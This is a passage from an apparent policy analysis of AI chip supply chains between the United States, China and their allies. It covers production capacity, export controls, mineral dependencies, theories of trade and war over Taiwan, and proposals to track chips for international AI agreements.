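By the same numbers, wafers do not appear to be Huawei's tightest limit. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm². If 35% of them work, each wafer yields 24 two-die chips, so making 1.07 million Ascend 950s takes fewer than 4,000 wafers a month. Even if only 12% worked, it would take about 10,600 a month, still within Nikkei's low estimate. But phones and rival AI chips need the same wafers, and central and local governments help decide who gets them. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026,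 and it has raised prices (James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*).

SMIC's process also fits only half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030 because both companies will keep improving.

### CXMT's memory

As of late October 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to start limited production of HBM3E within two months. Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, citing Reuters' sources, that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to process 2.8 times as much silicon as SK Hynix for the same usable output. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

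Chinese chip designers want the memory anyway. Foreign HBM can cost several times the normal price on the black market, and in September Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their own chip prices by 20 to 50%.

CXMT should improve quickly. Epoch AI modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, using forecasts that CXMT will devote over three times as many wafers to HBM in 2028 as in 2026.

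| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power (the two multiplied) | About 200 times | About 100 times |

China closes most of the gap in memory, but Nvidia gets so much more computing out of each gigabyte that the total gap only halves. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei does somewhat better by memory speed, which matters more for running models, rising from 1.4% of Nvidia's output to 3.2%.

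These percentages can understate China's capacity to use AI, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, when over a billion people already use AI. China could therefore fall further behind at the frontier and still have enough domestic chips to use AI across most of its economy.

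### Machines and the work towards EUV

China now builds immersion lithography machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns with older deep ultraviolet technology. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. China makes about five of these machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

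Five lithography machines a year would not support Beijing's plans. Without EUV, a factory has to print a fine layer in several passes. Suppose each advanced wafer needs 50 passes and each machine can do 170,000 passes a month, roughly what a good ASML machine can do. Producing 100,000 wafers a month nationally would then take about 29 machines, or six years of Chinese production. SMIC's expansion therefore depends on China's stockpile of ASML machines and on keeping them in repair.

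A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source (Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's current machines use around 500 watts, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. Langdao Silex claims that 90% of the source's parts are Chinese and promises a commercial product in three to five years. But a complete machine also needs mirrors like those from Zeiss, and a stage that positions wafers to within about a nanometre.

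A separate team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, finished a prototype of a whole machine in early 2025, according to a Reuters report that December. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. As of August 2026, the machine had produced none. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that US export controls are pointless. ASML took about two decades to develop the first viable machine, but China knows that it can be done and has hired people who did it.

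Huawei plans to get around the problem by stacking two layers of circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It will use this in phone chips first, and the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Both layers have to work, so if each phone-chip layer has a 70% yield, about half of the stacked phone chips would be good. Almost all stacks of two 800 mm² dies would fail. China's strength in packaging helps, but the best bonding machines come from Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers provided 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei's plan to do without one set of foreign machines therefore relies on another set, which export controls mostly don't yet cover.

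### China's own export controls on AI

Beijing is starting to restrict technology exports too. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreign customers could still use it through a website, an app or an API. Until the ministry publishes a final list, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

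The draft exempts technology that is already public, so foreign users of Chinese open-weight models could keep using the ones they have. Future open releases would go through a simplified licensing process, but officials could still block them. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse.

The rules may affect Chinese cloud companies in South-East Asia most. The US rule of November 2026 makes it harder for them to rent Nvidia chips there, and China's rule could make it harder for them to run their best closed models on any chips they do get.

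### What American factories make

The United States needs very little from China to make an AI processor. Making everything at home would take much longer. The times below are again rough estimates.

| Step | Made in the United States | Main foreign sources | Time to manage without China | Time to make it all at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and software | Nearly all | Few | Already possible | Already possible |
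| Processors | TSMC and Intel in Arizona | Taiwan | Already possible | Five to ten years |
| HBM | Almost none | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Already possible | Five years or more |
| Advanced packaging | Some, mainly at Intel | Taiwan | Already possible | Three to five years |
| EUV machines | Light sources, in San Diego | Netherlands, Germany | Already possible | Ten years or more |
| Coatings and substrates | Some | Japan, Taiwan | Mostly possible | Five years or more |
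| Circuit boards and simple chips | Some | China, Taiwan, South-East Asia | Three to five years | Probably not worth doing |
| Gallium and heavy rare earths | Very little | China | Three to seven years | Longer |

TSMC's first Arizona factory began making 4-nanometre chips in volume in late 2024, and in October 2025 it produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TSMC originally planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there. If a million AI chips take about 50,000 wafers, as in the earlier example, that monthly output would be enough for 4.8 million chips a year, or four-fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output. But Apple and AMD use the factory too, and Nvidia is moving to Rubin, which needs a 3-nanometre process. TSMC plans to start that process in Arizona in 2027.

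Most wafers from TSMC's Arizona plant have to be shipped to Taiwan, where the company does its advanced packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, began building a $7 billion site in Arizona in October 2025 and aims to open it in early 2028. Until then, a blockade of Taiwan would leave TSMC's Arizona plant with hardly anywhere to send its processors for packaging. Intel's plant in New Mexico is the main alternative, though customers would first have to redesign their packages for it.

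Intel makes its own processors in Arizona on a process called 18A, its rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre generation, but it has struggled to win large outside customers. Samsung has been equipping a 2-nanometre factory in Taylor, Texas, and in July 2025 signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla.

Memory is the largest gap. Micron is American, but it makes its HBM mostly in Taiwan and Japan, and its factory in Virginia produces older types of memory. Micron expects the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in 2027, and it broke ground on another in New York in January 2026. SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, using memory dies from South Korea.

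### Subsidies, government stakes and tariffs

The CHIPS and Science Act awarded about $6.6 billion to TSMC, $7.9 billion to Intel, $4.7 billion to Samsung and $6.2 billion to Micron. Congress also raised a tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% in 2025. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group forecast that by 2032 the United States would have 28% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors, up from nothing in 2022, and China would have about 2%. The association had lobbied for the subsidies, and the forecast assumed that companies would finish the projects they had announced.

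The US government's stake in Intel probably did less to expand domestic chip production. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, but it had already awarded Intel all of that money through grants and a contract for secure production, so the deal did not pay for an extra factory.

The effect of tariffs is harder to judge. In January 2026 President Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and exempted those destined for American data centres. The tariff mainly collects the government's cut of H200 sales to China, so it gives Nvidia little reason to manufacture chips in the United States. The threat of wider tariffs may have done more to bring production there. The same month, Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. TSMC was already expanding in Arizona, partly because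 its customers wanted it to, so some of that money would have come anyway.

The United States has moved slowly on older chips. In December 2025 it ruled that China's support for its makers of these chips was unfair, but it put off any extra tariff until June 2027. American factories would have had trouble replacing the Chinese chips before then.

Making chips in Arizona costs more, but the difference may be smaller than people feared. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips made in Arizona would cost 5% to 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan.

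### Minerals

The United States depends on China most for minerals, although they are a tiny part of a chip's cost. All the gallium sold in a year is worth far less than one leading-edge chip factory. A market that small attracts few investors, and China can ruin a new competitor by temporarily cutting prices.

The US government has therefore started to guarantee prices. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare earth mine. It also promised the company at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, when the market price was around $60. MP is also building a second magnet factory, due to start in 2028. Its mine in California is rich in light rare earths but poor in dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths that China has restricted since April 2025. The Australian company Lynas began separating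 dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, in small quantities.

Gallium may be quicker to replace. Refineries extract it from the liquid left over when they turn bauxite into alumina, so a company can add equipment to an existing refinery rather than open a mine. Alcoa has planned such a project in Western Australia with support from the American, Australian and Japanese governments, and it could supply about a tenth of world demand. Korea Zinc plans to produce gallium and germanium in Tennessee from about 2029.

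China has mineral weaknesses of its own. It imports helium, and it gets much of its heavy rare earth ore from Myanmar, where fighting has interrupted supplies. Silicon crystals grow in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, and most of the best quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

### Why a factory isn't enough

Even if factories in Arizona could supply every AI processor the United States wanted, the EUV machines, coatings and memory would still come from abroad. Similarly, if SMIC solved its yield problems, each new factory would still need more machines, spare parts and software than Chinese firms can supply.

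The suppliers also improve together. TSMC, ASML and the coating makers test new materials on each other's equipment years before a process goes into production. A country that copied every machine on sale in 2026 would still be behind when it finished, because the existing suppliers would have improved theirs in the meantime. Epoch AI forecasts the same effect for Huawei, whose chips would still be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030 even if it met all its targets.

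### Pax Silica and the allied plans

An allied supply chain avoids much of this duplication. Each member keeps doing what it is good at, and the group tries to remove China from the steps where it has too much power. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on cooperation over minerals, chips, computing and energy. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The Gulf states contribute money and energy, and Australia contributes minerals.

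The declaration isn't binding, so it doesn't oblige anyone to buy a more expensive Australian mineral instead of a Chinese one. Members may also disagree about how far to go, since South Korean and Japanese companies earn a lot in China, and Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories there. No allied supply chain for AI chips could work without Taiwan and the Netherlands, which took part in the first meeting but didn't sign the declaration there.

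Europe's plans have gone badly so far. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed for 20% of world chip production by 2030, but in 2025 the EU's auditors cited a forecast of 11.7%. Intel cancelled a large factory in Magdeburg that July. TSMC is building one in Dresden with three European companies, mainly for car and industrial chips, at 12 nanometres and above. Europe's contribution to AI chips will probably remain ASML's machines and Zeiss's optics.

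Japan is more ambitious. Its government has committed well over ¥1.7 trillion (about $11 billion) to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that wants to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. Rapidus made a working test transistor in July 2025, but it has never run a commercial factory and would be trying to skip several generations of chips that gave TSMC its experience. TSMC's second factory in Kumamoto, where it now plans to make 3-nanometre chips, is a more likely source of extra supply outside Taiwan, but it wouldn't give customers a second company to buy from.

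### What separation would cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of self-sufficiency comes from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. They estimated that building enough capacity for each major region to meet all its own demand at 2019 levels would take at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65%. The investment would be larger today because demand has grown enormously since 2019. They also assumed that every region could master every step of the supply chain, which is what China finds hardest.

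In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund modelled the effects on the whole economy if the world divided between rival technology hubs, with less high-tech trade and a slower spread of knowledge. Many countries lost around 5% of their output in the model. Góes and Bekkers, writing for the World Trade Organization in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022), assumed that nearly all trade between an eastern and a western bloc became much more expensive. In their simulations, some regions were up to 12% worse off by 2040. Poorer countries lost most, because they learn a lot from the goods they import.

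These two results aren't forecasts of what chip decoupling alone would do. Góes and Bekkers included everything from food to machinery, and both models depend heavily on how much people learn through trade, which is hard to measure. Neither model includes any gain from being harder to blackmail.

For AI chips, money may matter less than these totals suggest. Components cost the four main designers about a quarter of what AI processors sell for. If separate supply chains made every component 50% more expensive and designers passed on exactly the added cost, the finished chip would cost about 12.5% more. AI companies have paid larger increases during the memory shortage. A ten-year wait for a machine that nobody else can build would be a much bigger problem for them.

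### What could separate by about 2031

The United States and its allies already make processors, HBM and advanced packaging without Chinese suppliers. They could probably also do without Chinese gallium, simple chips and circuit boards by then, if governments kept guaranteeing prices after the current alarm faded. Replacing Chinese heavy rare earths would take longer. The United States could not build a supply chain without its allies in the same period, mainly because it relies on them for EUV machines and memory.

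China could have its own chips for running most AI models, its own HBM a generation or two behind, and most of its own etching and packaging equipment. It probably could not have EUV machines, 3-nanometre processors or enough computing power to match the largest American training runs. EUV is the least certain of these, with estimates for the first useful Chinese machine ranging from 2028 to well after 2035. Judging by ASML's history, an early success would still leave several years of work. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers only began mass production with its machines in about 2019.

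## Would separate supply chains make countries safer?

A country that no longer buys critical parts from a rival is harder to blackmail. But if the rival no longer depends on that country either, it has less to lose by starting a war. Most of the argument over decoupling is about which of these effects is larger. AI chips complicate the question because some researchers want to keep production concentrated so that governments could one day enforce limits on AI.

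### Blackmail and wartime supply

Supporters of separation can point to the rare earth dispute of 2025, when shortages closed car plants and the US government made concessions on chip software to get more of the metals. *The False Case for Cooperation With China* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that China is an economic predator and that supporters of engagement treat good relations as an end in themselves.

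Dependence can also weaken a country's response to a war elsewhere. Johnson et al. (2023), who want American firms to leave China, point out that the EU paid Russia €140 billion in the year from March 2022 because it was reluctant to stop buying Russian energy. Armed forces have even more reason to worry, since an enemy could stop supplying them on the first day of a war, and they can't reliably inspect an advanced chip for tampering.

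In *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, the political scientist Mariya Grinberg (2026) argues that enemies often keep trading during wars, contrary to the assumption behind these fears. Britain licensed imports of German hosiery needles during the First World War because its textile industry needed them. Russian gas flowed through Ukraine for almost three years after the 2022 invasion.

In her account, a government at war asks how long the enemy would need to turn a product into military strength. If that would take longer than the war, selling the product is fairly safe. It also asks whether ending the trade would permanently damage one of its own key industries. She expects any war between the United States and China to be short and limited because both have nuclear weapons, and she therefore expects much of their trade to continue. To stop American arms production, China would have to cut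 off supplies to the whole world for a long time. Otherwise the United States could use stocks or buy through other countries. It would pay a higher price only while the crisis lasted, whereas subsidies for domestic industries would cost money every year.

The evidence on minerals is mixed. Traders got round China's antimony ban, but the rare earth licences applied to every country, and carmakers outside the United States ran short too. Grinberg is mainly concerned with defence production, which needs much less metal than carmaking, yet the Pentagon's suppliers were still short of Chinese minerals in October 2026. Her theory is also less reassuring about chips. An army can use a finished AI processor almost as soon as it is installed, so AI processors would probably be among the first goods to stop being traded.

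In *Mutually Assured Disruption*, Columbia University political scientist Thomas Christensen (2023) offers a better answer to the blackmail problem. He recommends buying from several countries and getting allies to agree to retaliate together, so that China would hesitate to threaten any one of them. That works where other suppliers exist, but for heavy rare earths somebody would first have to pay for new mines and refineries, so diversifying would be much like building a separate supply chain.

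### Does mutual dependence keep the peace?

Christensen mainly argues that shared production is one reason there had been no war between states in East Asia since 1979, despite the region's many territorial disputes. He admits that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise, but he gives two examples of Chinese restraint.

- **Taiwan:** When Beijing punishes Taiwan economically, it mostly picks goods such as fruit and soft drinks. It spares electronics and telecommunications, which make up about 70% of Taiwan's exports to the mainland, because Chinese factories need the parts.
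- **Russia:** China had not sold Russia large numbers of weapons for its war in Ukraine. Christensen credits the threat of sanctions, including an American threat to cut off equipment for China's ordinary chip factories.

The Taiwan example is good evidence that Beijing avoids hurting its own factories in a political quarrel. It is weaker evidence about war, because a government might accept far larger losses over sovereignty than over a visit by an American politician. The Russian example is less convincing than it used to be. In 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that about 90% of the microelectronics Russia imported came from China. The region's record of peace has also been broken, since Thailand and Cambodia fought across their border in 2025.

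Stephen Brooks and Ben Vagle argue for keeping economic ties with China in their book *Command of Commerce*. They modelled a wartime cutoff of trade and investment with China by Western countries acting together. According to a review by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, China's short-run losses in the model were 5 to 11 times America's, and its growth slowed permanently while the United States and its allies recovered. At a seminar held by RSIS, a Singapore research school, Brooks therefore warned against decoupling in peacetime, since the United States can't threaten to cut off trade it has already ended.

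The model assumes that allies would join in. Brooks accepts that other East Asian economies would suffer more than the US economy, so Beijing might reasonably doubt the allies' resolve and take the threat less seriously.

Brooks and Vagle also describe something closer to one-sided dependence than mutual dependence. The best position for the United States alone is to sell goods China needs without needing Chinese goods itself, and China would like the opposite. Evan Medeiros, a professor at Georgetown University, calls this a "race for leverage" in Foreign Press' *How the US-China Race Shifted from Tariffs to Chokepoints*. If both countries become independent, neither will have much left to threaten the other with. Da (2025), in *Strategic Decoupling and Its Implications for US-China Relations*, thinks this could reduce their reasons to negotiate and increase uncertainty over Taiwan, though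 it might also leave room for a new start later.

### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that trade can prevent wars or cause them, depending on whether leaders expect it to last. Trade makes a country richer but leaves it exposed if others cut it off. Leaders who expect trade to continue have good reason to keep the peace, but those who expect to lose it may decide to fight while they are still strong.

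A rough sum shows how this works:

value of peace = (chance that trade continues × gain from trade) − (chance that it stops × loss from being cut off)

Suppose the gain is 100, the loss is 60, and leaders value going to war at −40, after counting destruction, sanctions and anything they might capture.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 − 6 = 84 | Peace |
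| 50% | 50 − 30 = 20 | Peace |
| 5% | 5 − 57 = −52 | War |

The numbers are invented. The three rows differ only in the leaders' expectations, so today's volume of trade could be the same in all of them. With these numbers, moderate pessimism about trade isn't enough to make war look better. Leaders would have to put the chance of continued trade below 12.5%, and a more destructive war would lower that threshold further.

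In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) compared China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for imported oil. Japan, his main example, attacked the United States in 1941 after an American embargo. Copeland advised Washington to assure Beijing that it would keep getting the chips, even if it could not have the Dutch machines used to make them.

Two months later, the US government did nearly the opposite and restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those made in Taiwan. China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since, which counts against any simple version of the theory, in which losing the chips leads to war. But this is only a partial test, because China can still buy ordinary Taiwanese chips, its companies have smuggled or rented many of the restricted ones, and its leaders may expect Chinese factories to catch up. Expectations are also hard to observe,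 so analysts may be tempted to infer them afterwards from whether a war happened.

It may be too late for Copeland's advice. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that a pause in the controls doesn't change Beijing's plans because Beijing knows Washington could restrict chips again. The brief ban on Nvidia's H20 probably strengthened that belief. No president can bind later American governments, so a promise of future chips would be worth little.

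### Does Taiwan's chip industry deter an invasion?

The journalist Craig Addison suggested in 2000 that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island, a theory known as the silicon shield. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, popularised it in 2021. According to this theory, Beijing won't risk its own chip supply by attacking Taiwan, and the United States and others would defend the island to protect theirs.

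Few of the experts who spoke to Domino Theory, a news site in Taiwan, still defend the claim about China. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, thought it was more accurate in 2000, when China needed Taiwan's help to build up its technology industry. Chien-Huei Wu of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, said that China would invade out of nationalism, whatever happened to TSMC. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that semiconductors would neither cause China to invade nor stop it from invading.

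Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the amount of trade matters less for peace than whether it includes things nobody can replace. If TSMC could run entirely on Taiwanese supplies, China would have a good reason to seize it. But its factories need ASML's machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals, and these supplies would stop if China seized it. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the EUV machines remotely. Pham and Scholten call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

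This convincingly answers the comparison with 1941, because China could not capture TSMC and keep making advanced chips the way Japan could capture an oilfield and pump the oil. But it removes only one motive for invading. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024), from a think tank that favours military restraint, calls the factories a "hollow prize" but still considers them a weak deterrent, because Beijing may accept enormous losses if it thinks it is losing the chance to unify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* agrees that the chips would make an attack more harmful to China, but expects China to attack anyway if Taiwan formally declared independence.

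US export controls have weakened the deterrent as well. TSMC's best AI processors now go mostly to American companies, so a war that stopped production would set American AI developers back further than Chinese ones. China would still lose heavily in ordinary chips and trade with the West, and those losses are probably a stronger reason for caution than the loss of AI chips.

The claim about American help is harder to dismiss. Domino Theory reported in 2024 that the US government had notified Congress of at least 41 arms sales to Taiwan since talks about TSMC's Arizona factory began in 2017, compared with 27 in the previous decade. China's armed forces also grew stronger over those years, which would explain the increase even if chips had no effect. Wu thinks that Washington cares more about its position in Asia and its defence treaty with Japan than about chips.

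If chips do matter to Washington, making them in Arizona could leave Taiwan less safe. Pham and Scholten worry that a United States with its own complete supply chain would be less willing to defend the island. They don't object to TSMC's Arizona factories, which still need suppliers in many allied countries. A 2024 article in The Diplomat defending the silicon shield concedes that the industry can also endanger Taiwan, since China may covet it and Washington may press Taiwan to move more of it abroad.

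Some American strategists would rather deter China with a direct threat. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal proposed threatening to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invaded. A reply from the Council on Foreign Relations called this unnecessary, because China couldn't run the factories anyway, and counterproductive, because Taiwanese people might not trust a partner that planned to wreck their economy.

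All these arguments mainly concern an invasion. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager, 2026) describes smaller tests of Taiwan's defences as the main danger now. China could inspect ships or blockade ports for a few weeks without having to run a chip factory, and it could stop if the economic damage grew too large.

### Would AI agreements be harder to enforce?

Researchers who want governments to be able to limit AI have a different reason to oppose separate supply chains. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the concentrated chip industry a "governance asset". A government that wants to know who could train a dangerous model has to know where the chips are, which is much easier while only a few factories make them. Barnett wants governments to keep chipmaking machines out of any country that is unlikely to accept inspections later.

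*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that depends on this. Superintelligence here means AI much better than people at every mental task, and Scher and colleagues fear it could cause human extinction. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
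|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| More than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place | Only in monitored buildings |

If each chip performs a thousand trillion operations a second, 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. But 10,000 hidden chips would reach the banned level in 28 hours, or perhaps three days at realistic speeds. Even the lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 10,000.

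Concentrated production makes new chips easier to track, but it does little to help governments find chips that owners have already hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work because TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers are so hard to replace, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Of the three tasks, finding hidden chips would fail first. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

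A separate Chinese supply chain would add factories to watch, but not necessarily too many, because China's advanced chips also come from a handful of plants. If Beijing signed a treaty, inspectors could visit SMIC and CXMT as well as TSMC and SK Hynix. The loss would be larger if Beijing refused to sign, because the United States and its allies could no longer restrict the supply of new chips without China's consent, as they can now.

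Although a concentrated chip supply makes a treaty limiting everyone's AI easier to enforce, China might be more willing to sign one if its own supply were secure. A government that depends on the other main party for its chips would be hard to persuade, since that party could cheat and then cut off supplies.

A shared supply chain also gives a few companies and governments power over everyone else. The US order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut off access for allied governments, which had no say in it. Under the draft treaty, the US and Chinese governments would start with control over the most important technology of the time, and smaller countries would have to trust them both. Scher and colleagues want to keep the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

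Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty's system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close. To a reader who doubts that it is, the treaty would create a large and certain concentration of power to prevent an uncertain one. Scher and colleagues suggest limits on the inspectors' authority, shared control and public reporting, but these safeguards would mostly depend on the same two governments.

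Barnett's proposals have a similar difficulty. He lists AI companies' political influence among the things that could stop governments from acting. Yet he also recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large data centres. That would make chips easier to locate, but it would give more business and influence to the cloud companies, several of which are also leading AI developers.

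The two proposals for limiting AI aren't independent. Both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, and Barnett co-wrote the draft treaty.

### Restricting a few technologies and trading in the rest

The Biden administration's answer was a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses and normal trade in everything else. In principle, this slows China's military development and still leaves both countries with a lot to lose.

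Christensen objects that the range of restricted trade keeps growing. He uses the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion. Brute force weakens an opponent whatever it does, while coercion threatens harm only if the opponent misbehaves. Coercion therefore works only if the opponent believes it can avoid the harm by behaving well. Chip controls are brute force, because nothing China is likely to do soon would persuade Washington to lift them. The threat of sweeping sanctions after an attack on Taiwan is coercion. If the controls spread to more of ordinary trade, China may conclude that the sanctions will come whether or not it attacks.

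Pham and Scholten would give each control an expiry date and clear conditions for removing it. That makes sense for tariffs, but it is hard to think of a condition China could meet that would make Washington comfortable with China's army using the best AI chips.

In *On Day One*, Bromley and Freymann (2024) try to make the threat more believable without carrying it out now. They oppose full decoupling today, but want Washington to publish a plan for "avalanche decoupling" that would start on the first day of a Taiwan crisis. They would not use sanctions to force a complete break, which they think China could withstand. Grinberg replies that governments rarely end trade with an enemy completely, so China might not believe the plan. But because the plan depends on what China does, it would at least preserve the assurance that Christensen considers essential.

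Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls under President Biden, favors keeping strict controls on AI chips. In remarks published by the law firm Covington (2026), he argued that selling American AI technology to China gives the Chinese a foundation for building their own version, and that American firms have plenty of other customers. The Trump administration has loosened the controls. Pham and Scholten report that it cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that the loosening surprised him because the first Trump administration had started the restrictions.

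Even under a steady policy, it would be hard to keep chips away from armies, because the same processor can be used to recommend shoes, train a chatbot or analyse satellite pictures. Officials can set the limits in three ways.

- **By performance:** A speed limit is easy to check, but it treats a shop and a weapons laboratory alike, and designers can stay just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20.
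- **By buyer:** A blacklist can't stop a buyer from reselling its chips or setting up a new company. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), so it didn't have to wait for proof. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, points out that slower chips may still get through.
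- **By use:** This is closest to what governments care about, but they usually can't see what a chip is doing. The American exemption for recommender systems has this weakness.

Selective restrictions can limit the number of chips a buyer gets even when some are smuggled, because large orders are harder to smuggle than small ones. The restrictions are therefore better at slowing large AI developers than at keeping chips from armed forces, although officials usually defend them on military grounds.

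### An AI chip and a rare earth magnet

The United States and its allies control the supply of the best AI chips, and China controls the supply of the strongest heat-resistant magnets. Here is roughly how Washington would treat chips and magnets under each position.

| Position | AI chip | Rare earth magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Sell none to China, and move production to the United States or its allies | Pay for mines and magnet factories outside China |
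| Mutual dependence | Let China keep buying chips, and threaten to stop if it attacks Taiwan | Keep buying from China, and hold some stocks |
| Concentration for AI agreements | Keep production in few places and track every new chip | No particular view |
| Selective restriction | Block the fastest chips and sell the rest | Buy magnets for weapons elsewhere, and the rest from China |

Separation makes more sense for magnets than for chips. Magnets don't become outdated in two years, so a stockpile keeps its value, and a new supplier doesn't have to catch up with a rival that improves every year. Separation would also be fairly cheap. If the US government paid $50 a kilogram above the market price for 10,000 tonnes of light rare earths a year, roughly the premium in its 2025 deal with MP Materials, it would spend $500 million a year, or 2% of the cost of a large TSMC factory. Building a separate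 supply of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium would take longer.

Buying magnets elsewhere also does little to weaken the restraint that Christensen values. China would lose some sales and a way to threaten the United States, but it would still need Western machines, software and customers. Refusing to sell chips to China does weaken that restraint, because it pushes China to stop needing them. Fear of tampering strengthens the case for buying chips from trusted suppliers, but it hardly applies to magnets, which have no circuits to tamper with.

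China also has trouble separating military from civilian uses. A magnet that helps steer a missile can be much like one in an electric car, and Beijing's ban on sales to the US military relies on customers to report honestly where the magnets go. If officials suspect cheating, they can delay civilian licences too, as they did in 2025.

Chips and rare-earth magnets are also linked through retaliation. In China Focus' *Interview With Amb. Daniel Kritenbrink on US-China Relations*, the former senior American diplomat describes how Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies' affiliates in 2025 and China answered with worldwide licensing for rare earths. As long as the United States needs Chinese magnets, Beijing can respond to each new chip restriction by limiting their supply. An American government that wants to keep restricting chips therefore has a strong reason to secure its magnet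 supply first.
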